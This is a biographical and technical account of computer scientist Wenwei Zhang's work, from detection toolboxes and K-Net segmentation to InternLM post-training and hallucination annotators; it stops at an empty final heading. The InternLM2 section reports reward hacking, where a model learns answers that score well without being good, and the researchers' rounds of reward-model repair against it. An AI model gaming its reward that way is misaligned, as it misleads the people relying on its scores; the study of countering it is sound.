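# Wenwei Zhang: from computer vision research to the InternLM language models

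## Education, internships and open-source detection software, 2015 to 2022

Wenwei Zhang (张文蔚) is a computer scientist at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where he has led a post-training team for the openly released InternLM language models since 2023. He previously worked in computer vision. He earned a doctorate at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, became a core developer of the open-source toolboxes MMDetection and MMDetection3D, and was first author of the segmentation method K-Net. More than a thousand other projects used the vision software, and several people who worked on it with him later worked at the Shanghai laboratory too. On his homepage, he lists his current research subjects as AI agents and the "self-improvement (scalable oversight)" of language models. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI output that people cannot check unaided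 or in sufficient quantity.

Object detection means drawing a box around each object in an image and naming its class. Segmentation labels pixels instead. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, so two adjacent cars merge into a single patch of "car". Instance segmentation gives each car its own outline, or mask, and panoptic segmentation does both at once. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main parts of post-training as supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well.

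### Wuhan, SenseTime and Singapore

Zhang studied software engineering at Wuhan University from September 2015 to June 2019. He reports in his July 2022 CV that he finished second of 305 students. He also lists a summer at York University in Toronto in 2018, where he worked on question answering using a method that encodes a text of any length as a fixed number of values. He therefore had some experience with language research before 2023, though the CV lists no paper from that summer.

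Zhang interned in the autonomous driving group of SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, from January to May 2018 and again from November 2018 to July 2019. This work led to two papers. The first was on segmenting road lanes. The second, with Zhang as first author, was on multi-object tracking, which involves recognizing that a car in one video frame is the same car as in the previous frame.

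Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Modality Multi-Object Tracking*, used a camera together with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that outputs a cloud of points in space. Earlier systems with learned features matched objects mainly by their appearance in the camera image, so they failed when the camera did. In the new system, a detector first draws boxes around the objects in two consecutive frames. One network converts the image patch in each box into 512 numbers, and another does the same for the laser points along the box's line of sight. A fusion step combines the two sets of numbers, weighting each sensor by a learned estimate of its importance. The matching network receives the combined set as well as the two separate ones and trains on all three, so it can still work if one sensor fails.

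For every pair of boxes across the two frames, the matching network scores whether they show the same object. An optimiser picks the best-scoring set of links under a bookkeeping rule. A real object *k* in the new frame must either continue one existing track or start a new one:

$$y_k^{true} = \sum_j y_{jk}^{link} + y_k^{start}$$

where every *y* is 0 or 1.

On KITTI, a benchmark of driving recordings, the system reached a tracking accuracy of 84.77, a score that falls with each missed object, false alarm and swapped identity. The previous best method scored 84.24 with the same detections, and the new one cut identity swaps from 468 to 284. The score fell only to 84.53 when the researchers withheld the camera features, and to 84.59 without the laser features. The counts of missed objects and false alarms were identical in all three runs. The experiment removed the camera only from the matching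 step, because the boxes still came from a detector that works on camera images, so the small drop does not show that the system could track as well without a camera.

Zhang began his doctorate at NTU in July 2019 under Chen Change Loy, who directs the university's vision laboratory, MMLab@NTU. The lab's name echoes that of the Multimedia Laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where Loy had been a research assistant professor. An undated Underline biography, *Chen Change Loy*, gives his earlier NTU post as Nanyang Associate Professor, while MMLab@NTU's *Chen Change Loy* now lists a named chair in artificial intelligence. Loy co-authored eight of the nine papers on Zhang's 2022 CV. MMLab@NTU's alumni list dates the doctorate to 2023.

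### MMDetection

Three of Zhang's five co-authors on the tracking paper, including Loy, had also helped write *MMDetection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the June 2019 paper that introduced the toolbox of the same name. The toolbox is part of OpenMMLab, a family of open-source vision toolboxes, and grew out of code that a team called MMDet used to win the 2018 detection challenge on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Wenwei Zhang is not among the paper's 25 authors; the only Zhang listed is Zheng Zhang of Microsoft Research Asia. Wenwei Zhang began work as a core maintainer in October 2019, according to his CV.

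Kai Chen, the first author of the MMDetection paper, was then at CUHK. He moved to SenseTime Research by the end of 2019 and later also held a post at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chen co-wrote five of the nine papers on Zhang's CV, including K-Net. Dahua Lin, the last author of the MMDetection paper, was also at CUHK and then at its joint laboratory with SenseTime. Lin is the last author of two of Zhang's papers, both tied to competition entries.

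MMDetection builds on the observation that detectors that seem quite different share most of their parts. In Faster R-CNN, a classic two-stage detector, an image first passes through the *backbone*, typically a standard image-classification network without its last layer. The backbone turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording which visual patterns occur where. The *neck* reworks these maps, for example into a pyramid of several scales, so that both small and large objects can be detected. A first *head* scans every position of the maps and proposes regions that may contain an object. An extractor cuts out the features of each proposed region, and a second head identifies the object's class and corrects the box around it.

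Because the parts are separate, other detectors need only small changes. Adding a head that predicts masks turns Faster R-CNN into Mask R-CNN, which does instance segmentation. Removing the second stage and letting the first head give the final answers produces a single-stage detector such as RetinaNet. A configuration file names the parts and their settings, and the software assembles them. *Long Term Object Detection and Tracking in Collaborative Learning Environments* (2021), a paper by outside users, reports that once the data are in COCO's format, one can train several detectors just by changing configuration files. Training has a similar design, with a basic loop that only runs the model repeatedly and marked points where users attach their own code, such as before an epoch (one pass through the training data) or after a single step.

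The larger benefit was that researchers could compare detectors under the same conditions. A published detector usually came with its own code, image size and training schedule, any of which can shift the result by as much as the new idea does. Chen and colleagues trained many methods on the same COCO images, resized to the same maximum, with eight graphics processors, 16 images per step and a few fixed schedules. Their test of regression losses, the formulas that penalise badly placed boxes during training, shows how much settings can matter. They measured average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how well a detector finds objects and how tightly it places boxes. With every loss at its default weight, one called Bounded IoU scored 34.0, against 36.4 for the usual Smooth L1. With the best weight for each, the gap was 0.1, so a researcher who compared the defaults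 would have discarded a method that was about as good.

MMDetection's advantage over other toolboxes was the range of methods it covered, not its accuracy. In the same tests, its Mask R-CNN scored 37.4 AP on boxes, against 37.8 for Detectron, Facebook's toolbox. But by the time of the June 2019 paper, MMDetection included many methods that the others lacked and offered trained weights for more than 200 models.

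### MMDetection3D

Zhang has a much stronger claim to authorship of the second toolbox, MMDetection3D, which came out in July 2020. He writes on his homepage that he built and released it, and that he has led the development of both toolboxes since 2020. His CV lists him more plainly as "core maintainer & developer" of both and dates the 3D work from January 2020.

A 3D detector has to place a box in space, with depth as well as height and width. Laser points make this easier because they record distance, but they are scattered irregularly, and image networks need a grid. A common solution is to divide space into small cells, summarise the points in each cell and pass the resulting grid to a network much like an image detector's. MMDetection3D brought three kinds of detector into one framework: those that estimate depth from a single camera, those that use laser data, and those that combine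 sensors. It could also use everything in MMDetection, which by 2022 included more than 60 algorithms and 400 trained models. This matters most for detectors that combine sensors, such as MVX-Net, which takes image features from an ordinary Faster R-CNN and joins them to the laser points before the 3D stage begins.

MVX-Net was also the test case when Zhang studied, in 2020, why detectors with two sensors did barely better, and sometimes worse, than detectors with the laser alone. In *Exploring Data Augmentation for Multi-Modality 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Wang and Loy (2020) attributed the problem to the training data. Researchers trained laser-only detectors on scenes they had flipped, rotated and rescaled for variety. When a point cloud has a matching photograph, these changes move the points out of line with the pixels, so designers of two-sensor systems had mostly avoided them.

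Their solution logs every change. To find the pixel that belongs to a laser point, the software undoes the point cloud's changes in reverse order, projects the point onto the original photograph and then replays the photograph's own changes, so any reversible alteration can be used. The three also adapted cut and paste, which drops objects from other scenes into the current one. A pasted car that does not overlap other objects when seen from above may still be behind a truck in the photograph, and its laser points would pick up the truck's colours. The software therefore rejects a paste that would hide too much of any object. It draws the limit at random from four values so that the detector still trains on some partly hidden objects.

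This, together with some changes to the network and its training, raised MVX-Net's mean average precision by 11.3 points on KITTI and 5.8 on nuScenes, another driving benchmark. The size of the gain supports the diagnosis, though not all of it came from augmentation. Zhang, Wang and Loy published a later version, *Improving Data Augmentation for Multi-Modality 3D Object Detection*, at a 2023 ICLR workshop.

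### Competition entries

The toolbox developers also entered competitions as teams, and Zhang's papers from these years describe parts of the entries. Team MMDet won the 2019 COCO detection challenge among entries that used no external data. (It is listed as the instance segmentation challenge in the honours list on Zhang's CV, but appears as the detection challenge in the paper, on the homepage and elsewhere in the CV.) The paper behind the entry, *Side-Aware Boundary Localization for More Precise Object Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), starts from the observation that people drawing boxes by hand find it easier to line up one side at a time than to move and resize the whole box. The detector also locates each side separately. It first picks one of seven strips in which the edge probably lies, then predicts the exact offset from that strip's centre line. On a Faster R-CNN,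 this raised AP from 38.8 to 41.8 and increased running time by about 10 per cent.

An appendix shows how twelve additions raised the winning system, which began as a Mask R-CNN, from 37.3 to 57.2 AP on the validation images. The side-by-side method added 2.7 points, the second-largest single gain. Much of the rest came from bigger networks, more varied training data and combining several models.

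In 2020 the team took third place in the challenge on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories, some of which appear in fewer than a dozen training images. Rare categories suffer because every picture of something common also teaches the classifier to suppress them. The remedy of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Seesaw Loss for Long-Tailed Instance Segmentation*, multiplies that suppression by a factor that depends on how often the classes have occurred. If the common class has $N_i$ examples so far and the rare one $N_j$, the factor is

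$$\left(\frac{N_j}{N_i}\right)^{p}$$

With their setting of *p* = 0.8, a class a hundred times rarer receives about 2.5 per cent of the usual penalty. With this reduction alone, the classifier would predict rare classes too often, so a second factor raises the penalty again whenever it rates a wrong class above the right one. If the wrong class gets twice the probability, the penalty quadruples. The method added 6.0 points of AP under ordinary sampling but only 2.1 when training already used images of rare categories more often, which suggests that the two remedies have partly the same effect.

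Also in 2020, the MMDet3D team finished third in the nuScenes detection challenge and won the award for best PKL, a measure of how much a detector's mistakes would change the route a driving system plans. Zhang's CV lists the two-sensor augmentation work as a key component of the entry.

### Adoption and maintenance

MMDetection had about 20,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2022 and 32,300 in January 2026, according to the profile of Zhang's account, ZwwWayne. MMDetection3D rose from 2,600 to 6,200 stars over the same period. Stars are bookmarks and measure interest more than use, but Zhang also counted more than 1,200 projects that had used MMDetection by July 2022.

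The open-source software index ecosyste.ms counts 483 contributors to MMDetection and attributes about an eighth of the changes to the most active one. In one release note, MMDetection's developers thank ZwwWayne as one of eleven contributors. These records are consistent with Zhang's statement that he led the project, but they don't confirm it.

Development of MMDetection has since stopped or nearly stopped. The last release was on 5 January 2024. In December 2025, Good First Issue's *open-mmlab/mmdetection* page listed 1,945 open issues and dated the most recent code change to 21 August 2024. At least one outside copy is still being developed, and its *Changelog* describes it as actively maintained.

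MMDetection may have lost support because its staff moved to InternLM. *MMdetection is not supported anymore* (2025), a blog post, quotes a GitHub user who wrote that they had. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but researchers' affiliations are consistent with it, though they show only who worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory, not who worked on InternLM. Among the Seesaw Loss paper's ten authors, Kai Chen already worked at the laboratory when the paper appeared, Zhang joined after the doctorate, and Liu and colleagues place Jiaqi Wang, Yuhang Cao and Yuhang Zang there in 2026.

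## K-Net and the doctoral research on segmentation, 2021 to 2023

Until about 2021, researchers mostly built separate systems for semantic, instance and panoptic segmentation, although all three tasks involve sorting an image's pixels into groups. In *K-Net*, his best-known doctoral work, Zhang tried to handle all three with one design. *K-Net* appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Zhang was first author, with Jiangmiao Pang, Kai Chen and Chen Change Loy.

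Semantic segmentation was the simplest of the three because the list of classes is known in advance. The network's feature map holds a short list of numbers for each pixel, and the system learns a *kernel*, a list of the same length, for each class. The dot product of the two lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is the pixel's score for that class. The system assigns each pixel to the class with the highest score.

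This doesn't work for individual objects, since the number of cars varies from image to image and two cars may look alike. Mask R-CNN therefore draws boxes first and then predicts a mask inside each. Other systems labelled the pixels by class and then grouped them into objects. Many methods also found the same object several times and needed non-maximum suppression, which keeps the best of several overlapping candidates and deletes the rest. Panoptic systems usually combined a semantic part with an instance part. *Transformer-Based Visual Segmentation*, a survey that Zhang co-wrote (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2023), describes most of them as complex and "highly engineered".

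### How K-Net works

K-Net uses kernels for objects too, with the restriction that each kernel may produce the mask of at most one object. It has a fixed number of them, 100 by default. Their starting values come from training and are the same for every image. If $F$ is the feature map and $K_0$ the set of starting kernels, the first masks are

$$M_0 = \sigma(K_0 * F)$$

where $*$ takes the dot product of every kernel with every pixel, and $\sigma$ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. In instance segmentation, a pixel belongs to a mask if its value is above 0.5, which means that its score was positive.

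Fixed kernels are too crude to separate the objects in every possible image, so K-Net adapts them to the one at hand. For each kernel, it first adds up the features of the pixels in the current mask:

$$F^K = \sum_{u,v} M_{i-1}(u,v)\cdot F(u,v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ give the pixel's position and $i$ counts the rounds. K-Net then mixes this sum with the old kernel:

$$K' = G^K \otimes p(K_{i-1}) + G^F \otimes q(F^K)$$

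Here $K'$ is the mixed kernel, $\otimes$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $p$ and $q$ are small learned layers. The gates $G^F$ and $G^K$ are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the sum and the old kernel together. K-Net uses gates because early masks often include pixels from neighbouring objects, and a low gate value reduces the effect of those pixels on the mixed kernel. K-Net then applies attention, the central operation in the transformer networks used for language, which adds to each kernel a weighted mix of the others. The new kernels produce new masks, and K-Net runs the whole cycle three times.

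A four-pixel toy image illustrates a kernel update. Pixels 1 and 2 belong to a car on the left, and pixels 3 and 4 belong to a car on the right. Each pixel has two features. Kernel A starts at (1, 2) and kernel B at (−1, −2). For simplicity, the example rounds the masks to 0 or 1, adds the sum directly to the old kernel, and omits the gates and the attention step.

| Pixel | Features | A before | B before | A after | B after |
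|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left car) | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 6 | −10 |
| 2 (left car) | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 (right car) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 3 | −9 | 15 |
| 4 (right car) | (−2, −1) | −4 | 4 | −8 | 14 |

Each mask consists of the pixels with positive scores. At first, A's mask contains only pixel 1, while B's contains pixels 2, 3 and 4. The features in A's mask add up to (2, 0), so A becomes (3, 2). Those in B's mask add up to (−4, −2), so B becomes (−5, −4). With the new kernels, pixel 2 moves from B's mask to A's, and both masks are correct. The update worked because most of B's first mask was correct, so the sum moved B towards the features of the right-hand car.

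Each semantic kernel has a fixed class, but instance kernels are not assigned to particular objects in advance. During training, an algorithm therefore compares every predicted mask with every true one and chooses the one-to-one matching with the lowest total error. Matched kernels learn to reproduce their true masks, and the others learn to predict that no object is present. Because only one kernel can be matched to each object, the network learns to avoid duplicates and needs no non-maximum suppression. DETR, a 2020 detector, had already used this kind of matching with boxes, whereas K-Net matches only masks and never predicts boxes.

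For panoptic segmentation, K-Net combines the instance kernels with one kernel for each class of "stuff", which means regions without countable objects, such as sky or road. For semantic segmentation, researchers can attach the update rounds to an existing system to refine its class kernels.

### Results

The standard measures all start from intersection over union (IoU), the area that a predicted and a true mask share divided by the area they cover together. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the classes and is the usual score for semantic segmentation. For instance segmentation, researchers use average precision (AP) as in object detection, but with masks in place of boxes. Panoptic quality (PQ) counts a predicted segment as correct if its IoU with a true segment of the same class is above 0.5:

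$$PQ = \frac{\text{sum of the IoUs of correct segments}}{\text{correct} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{false} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{missed}}$$

It is an average over classes, and all three scores appear here on a scale of 0 to 100.

K-Net scored 47.1 PQ on the COCO validation images with ResNet-50, a medium-sized backbone, after 36 passes through the training data. Panoptic FCN, an earlier method that also used kernels, scored 43.6 with the same backbone and number of passes. With Swin-L, a much larger transformer backbone, K-Net scored 55.2 on COCO's test images, the best published result for a single model at the time. The next-best results were 54.4 for Panoptic SegFormer, which used a different backbone, and 53.3 for MaskFormer, which used a version of Swin-L and 300 passes.

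Zhang and colleagues tested K-Net for semantic segmentation on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 classes. Adding K-Net to FCN, a simple older system, raised mIoU from 36.7 to 43.3. Three stronger systems with the same backbone gained only 1.1 to 1.3 points. They already had ways of using the wider context around each pixel, and K-Net probably gave FCN some of that ability. The best version, which used Swin-L and larger images, reached 54.3, beating the previous record of 53.5.

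K-Net's advantage in instance segmentation was speed. Cascade Mask R-CNN, an accurate but slow relative of Mask R-CNN, refines its boxes in several stages. The comparison used COCO's validation images, all models used ResNet-50, and speeds were measured on one V100 graphics processor.

| Model | AP | AP, small objects | AP, large objects | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 37.1 | 18.7 | 53.9 | 17.5 |
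| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 38.5 | 19.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |
| K-Net, 100 kernels | 37.8 | 16.9 | 57.5 | 21.2 |
| K-Net, 256 kernels | 38.6 | 19.1 | 57.7 | 19.8 |

With 256 kernels, K-Net matched Cascade Mask R-CNN at almost twice the speed and with half as many parameters. It did better on large objects but, with only 100 kernels, clearly worse on small ones. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Cascade Mask R-CNN did well on small objects because it rescales every object to a similar size before predicting the mask.

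The update rounds account for much of K-Net's accuracy. In a panoptic model, the starting kernels alone scored 33.0 PQ. One round raised this to 41.0, a second to 46.0 and a third only to 46.3. The researchers also tested the parts of a round on instance segmentation, with a shorter training run. Simple addition, much as in the toy example, scored 10.0 AP. Adding either the gates or the attention step alone gave 22.6 or 31.2, and using both gave 34.1.

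The researchers averaged each kernel's masks over 5,000 images and found that the kernels had specialised in objects of a certain size and position in the image. K-Net still confused neighbouring areas that had similar textures, and it missed objects in crowded scenes because the number of kernels limits how many it can detect. The researchers did not test it on corrupted images or deliberate attacks, and warned that this left the safety of applications uncertain.

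### From images to video

Zhang's 2019 tracker used separate networks to describe objects and match them across frames. *Video K-Net* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses K-Net's kernels for most of this work. Zhang shared first authorship of the CVPR paper with Xiangtai Li and Jiangmiao Pang. They had noticed that when K-Net processed a video one frame at a time, the same kernel often picked out the same car in successive frames. An updated kernel contains a summary of its object's appearance, so a tracker can compare kernels directly.

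The researchers tested this on KITTI-STEP, a set of driving videos, and measured segmentation and tracking quality (STQ). STQ is the geometric mean of two scores, one for giving pixels the right class and one for keeping each object's identity over time. An unmodified K-Net, with its kernels passed to an existing tracker, scored 67.5. Tracking with a separate appearance network gave 65.1.

Video K-Net adds three parts to K-Net. The first is a small network that converts each kernel into a code, and training makes the codes similar for the same object in two frames and different for different objects. This raised STQ to 69.3. The second, an attention step that feeds the other frame's kernels into the current ones, raised it to 70.2. The third uses earlier kernels to improve the new masks and brought the score to 70.9. Because objects move and change size, it must first update the old kernels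 with the new frame's features. Without that update, the score fell to 67.1, slightly below the unmodified K-Net.

These changes increased computation by only about 2.3 per cent. Video K-Net narrowly beat its best competitor, TubeFormer-DeepLab, by 0.71 to 0.70 on a scale of 0 to 1, and Li and colleagues reported noise of about 0.005 on that scale. TubeFormer-DeepLab was better at segmentation, while Video K-Net was better at tracking objects. Video K-Net used only one other frame at a time, which its developers named as its main limitation.

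### Learning without labels, and a faster detector

K-Net is trained on images in which people have outlined the objects. In 2022, Zhang, Pang and the same two colleagues published *Dense Siamese Network for Dense Unsupervised Learning*, which describes a method for learning from images without labels. The method makes two randomly cropped and altered versions of a photograph and trains a network to give matching outputs wherever the two show the same spot. It also groups similar pixels into regions, sums the features in each region much as K-Net does for its masks, and trains the network to make these sums match across the two versions. On a benchmark for semantic segmentation without labels, it beat the previous best method by 2.1 mIoU with about 28 per cent of the training compute. It helped less as preparation for ordinary training with labels, adding 0.4 AP on COCO instance segmentation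 over SimSiam, the simpler method it extends.

*RTMDet* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) returned to object detection, this time for real-time use. Zhang shared first authorship with Chengqi Lyu and by then listed affiliations with both Shanghai AI Laboratory and NTU. RTMDet uses larger filters that need little computation, so its basic building blocks cover a wider area of the image. During training, it matches predictions to objects partly by how well the predicted boxes fit. The design's largest gains barely reduced its speed, and RTMDet reached 52.8 AP on COCO at more than 300 images per second on an RTX 3090 graphics card. A version for instance segmentation generates kernels for each object, as K-Net does, but from positions across the image. The detector also went back to using non-maximum suppression.

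### What replaced K-Net

K-Net's panoptic record lasted only months. In December 2021, *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra et al., 2021) introduced Mask2Former, which scored 57.8 PQ on COCO's validation images against K-Net's 54.6. Both used Swin-L, but Mask2Former trained for 100 passes over the training data instead of 36 and could predict twice as many segments. With ResNet-50 and 100 segments each, the gap was larger, at 51.9 to 47.1, though Mask2Former still trained longer, for 50 passes. On ADE20K, Mask2Former reached 57.7 mIoU, 3.4 points above K-Net's best.

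Like K-Net, Mask2Former starts from a learned set of vectors, which it calls queries, turns each into a mask with a dot product, pairs them one to one with the true masks and refines them in rounds. In each round, a query takes in features only from inside its current mask. K-Net adds those features up, while Mask2Former uses attention to decide how much each pixel counts. Mask2Former also works through feature maps at three resolutions so that small objects are easier to find. Cheng and colleagues built on their own MaskFormer and on DETR, so the similarities don't show that Mask2Former was based on K-Net. They credited K-Net with extending this kind of training to instance segmentation.

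Transformer queries then became standard. The survey by Li and colleagues found that all the leading segmentation methods used transformers. *MGNiceNet* (2024) names OneFormer, which uses queries instead of K-Net's kernels, among the best panoptic methods of its time.

Researchers later used K-Net for more specialised work. *RT-K-Net* (2023) adapted it for real-time panoptic segmentation, and MGNiceNet, by the same researchers, extended RT-K-Net with depth estimates from a single camera. *DuckSegmentation* (2025) builds on K-Net to monitor farmed ducks, and *GTPBD* (2025), a dataset of terraced fields, includes K-Net in its comparison of methods.

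## The move to Shanghai AI Laboratory and the training of InternLM, 2023 to early 2025

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute that develops the Intern family of AI models. According to *Intern Large Models*, its profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the laboratory releases models openly, along with software for developing and using them. Zhang moved there gradually from Singapore, since he already listed the laboratory as an affiliation in 2022, the year before he finished his doctorate. On his homepage, he dates the start of his InternLM role to 2023, without giving a month, and describes the role as leading "a post-training team", not the whole project.

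Several of Zhang's colleagues from computer vision research also worked on InternLM. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao et al., 2024) describes the second generation of the models, which the laboratory had released that January. Its 100 authors include Zhang, Kai Chen, Dahua Lin, Jiaqi Wang, Yuhang Zang and Chengqi Lyu (spelled Lv), and the acknowledgements thank Yuhang Cao. Zang had also taken a doctorate under Loy in Singapore. Six of the ten people who wrote the Seesaw Loss paper in 2020 were still publishing together in 2025, when DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists them as authors of a reward model for images and text. These records support the anonymous comment that MMDetection's staff had moved to InternLM, at least for Chen, Lyu and Zhang.

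The InternLM2 report lists its authors alphabetically except for the last three, and does not give individual roles there or in the acknowledgements. It shows that Zhang worked on InternLM2, but not which parts he worked on.

### Post-training InternLM2

Cai and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 10 million examples, including conversations, mathematical problems, program code and calls to outside software. They then applied reinforcement learning, using a separate reward model to score the models' answers so that the models could learn to produce higher-scoring ones. They trained the reward model on up to 2.4 million pairs of answers, each with one better and one worse answer.

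People want different things from different answers, and these preferences can conflict. For example, the most helpful reply to a question about a dangerous subject may also be the most harmful. Meta had used separate reward models for such cases when developing its Llama 2 language model. The InternLM2 team used a single reward model and put an instruction before each conversation specifying which kind of preference to apply. In a test on public datasets, these instructions raised the reward model's precision from 68.3 to 75.4 per cent on summaries and from 72.1 to 77.2 on mathematics, but only from 72.5 to 73.2 on harmlessness.

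The training formula also gave more weight to difficult pairs. If $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the correct order of a pair, the loss is

$$L = -\left(1 - 2\max\left(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^{2}\log P$$

A pair that the model ranks correctly with 90 per cent confidence contributes only 4 per cent of its usual loss, while a pair it ranks wrongly contributes the full amount.

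Reinforcement learning often leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. Cai and colleagues therefore ran it in three rounds. After each round they looked for new forms of reward hacking and repaired the reward model using pairs that contrasted answers from early and late in the training. They report that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop a given form. Professional annotators also compared answers from different stages, which took longer but improved the reward model more generally. Their report contains no measurements of reward hacking before and after the repairs, so the evidence that the repairs worked is the researchers' account.

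Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on the finished models. It raised the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2's win rate from 8.0 to 21.8 per cent on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. But it lowered the model's score from 48.7 to 42.2 on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether answers obey instructions such as including certain keywords. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on AlpacaEval and declined on IFEval. In their discussion of IFEval, Cai and colleagues quote only the scores from before reinforcement learning.

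They tested tool use partly with T-Eval, a benchmark by Zehui Chen and others, with Zhang as third author. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) describes it as the largest available, with 23,305 test cases covering six skills such as planning and reviewing. Zehui Chen was also first author, and Zhang fifth, of *MindSearch* (2024), which presents an AI search system.

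### Checking answers against a reference

Zhang also worked on hallucinations, which are language model statements that are false or unsupported by the model's reference source. He was third author of HalluQA, a 2023 benchmark of 450 Chinese-language questions designed to provoke them. Three linked papers followed in 2024 and 2025. Zhang was third author of the first two and second author of the third, and on all three he and Kai Chen were the corresponding authors. In this field, that role often goes to the people who supervised the work.

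In the first paper, *ANAH*, Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) chose 800 well-known people, places, events and things. They paired each with a reference document from an encyclopedia such as Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike, and wrote roughly three questions that the document could answer. GPT-3.5 answered each question with access to the document, and an early InternLM model answered without it. GPT-4 then labelled every sentence of the answers, and people corrected the labels over several rounds. The dataset has 12,188 labelled sentences, 6,606 in English and 5,582 in Chinese.

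One of the questions asked about Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics. The answer had four sentences, which together show all four labels.

| Sentence, in short | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Khayyam was a mathematician and poet, best known for algebra and geometry | No hallucination | The document agrees |
| He wrote a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" | Contradictory | The document names a work on dividing a quadrant of a circle |
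| He worked on the theory of numbers and helped develop the decimal system | Unverifiable | The document does not mention the decimal system |
| I hope my reply is helpful | No fact | There is nothing to check |

The labels are partly a matter of judgement. The document says only that Khayyam's surviving works "include" certain titles, so a stricter reader might call the second sentence unverifiable. The third sentence is half right, but it gets only one label.

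In English, 57 per cent of the sentences written from memory contained a hallucination, compared with 9 per cent of those written with the document. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its figures are clear.) In Chinese, the shares were 64 and 24 per cent. Different models wrote the two sets of answers, so the document does not account for the whole difference.

Ji and colleagues also concluded that hallucinations accumulate. In English, a sentence had a 59 per cent chance of containing one if an earlier sentence in the answer did, and a 15 per cent chance otherwise. These figures are weak evidence that one error causes the next, because they appear to pool the two sets of answers. Pooling alone can produce such a gap, since an early error makes it more likely that the answer came from the weaker source. If each source produced half the answers and sentences went wrong independently,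 at rates of 57 and 9 per cent, the third sentence would be wrong about 49 per cent of the time after an earlier error and 18 per cent of the time otherwise.

The dataset's main purpose was to train annotators, models that label sentences automatically. The best annotator, built on a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, labelled 81.0 per cent of test sentences correctly. InternLM2 without this training scored 63.2 per cent, GPT-3.5 47.9 per cent and GPT-4 87.0 per cent. The annotators did slightly better on new questions about familiar topics than on new topics, so Ji and colleagues recommended adding new topics before adding more questions about existing ones.

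*ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji et al., 2024) did so without further human labelling. The researchers used the current annotator to label new answers, trained a better annotator on the enlarged dataset, and repeated the process. To reduce errors, they had the annotator judge each sentence several times and kept the most common judgement. The annotator first decided whether the sentence stated a fact, then found the relevant passage, and then chose a label.

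| Stage | What it added | Labelled sentences | Accuracy of the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original dataset | 12,188 | 84.9% |
| 2 | Answers from 13 more models | 209,241 | 88.2% |
| 3 | New topics, for a total of 3,172 | 822,520 | 89.6% |

The final annotator had only 7 billion parameters but scored higher than GPT-4 had in the first paper. The alternation improved the final accuracy, which was only 86.4 per cent on the same amount of data when the first annotator did all the labelling.

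The annotator can also improve answers directly. Gu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 write 36 answers to each question and kept the one with the lowest share of hallucinated sentences. This raised a measure of agreement with the correct answers from 25 to 37 per cent.

### How far to trust the annotators

The annotators compare text with a reference document and can do little without one. When Ji and colleagues removed the documents, the 20-billion-parameter annotator's accuracy on new topics fell from 80.2 to 59.5 per cent. About 57 per cent of all test sentences had the label "no hallucination", so giving every sentence that label would have been almost as accurate. The reliance on documents also affects what counts as an error. Gu and colleagues treat unverifiable sentences as hallucinations, so a true statement counts against a model if the document doesn't mention it.

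A second weakness is that GPT-4 drafted the labels, and its score of 87.0 per cent measures how often it agreed with people who had started from those drafts. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers tended to leave the drafts unchanged, and use this to explain why GPT-4 still did better at reproducing the reference passages. This tendency probably raised GPT-4's accuracy too, which makes ANAH-v2's higher score more impressive, but it probably also left some of GPT-4's mistakes in the labels used for training and testing. Models then produced all the labels in the second and third stages, so an error that reviewers missed at the start could spread without lowering the test score.

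Datasets from elsewhere are a better test. On the English dataset HaluEval, ANAH-v2 scored 81.5 per cent, compared with the previous best of 80.7 and GPT-4's 65.1. The first-stage annotator had already scored 79.9, so a dataset 67 times larger added less than two points. On HalluQA, the final annotator scored 94.4 per cent and GPT-4 scored 62.8. Gu and colleagues call both datasets third-party, although Zhang and Kai Chen co-authored HalluQA.

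They also used the annotator to compare 13 openly released models. The best, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, still hallucinated in 47 per cent of its sentences when it answered from memory. Gu and colleagues concluded that all the models did better in English than in Chinese. This is broadly true, and the gap was often largest for questions about people. When answering these from memory, the smaller InternLM2 had a hallucination rate of 87 per cent in Chinese and 48 per cent in English. One exception is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which had a rate of 7 per cent in Chinese and 45 per cent in English on the same subject when given documents. Neither paper's main results show how accurate the annotators are in each language. If they make more mistakes in Chinese, some of the gap may come from the measurement.

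### Rewarding only the true sentences

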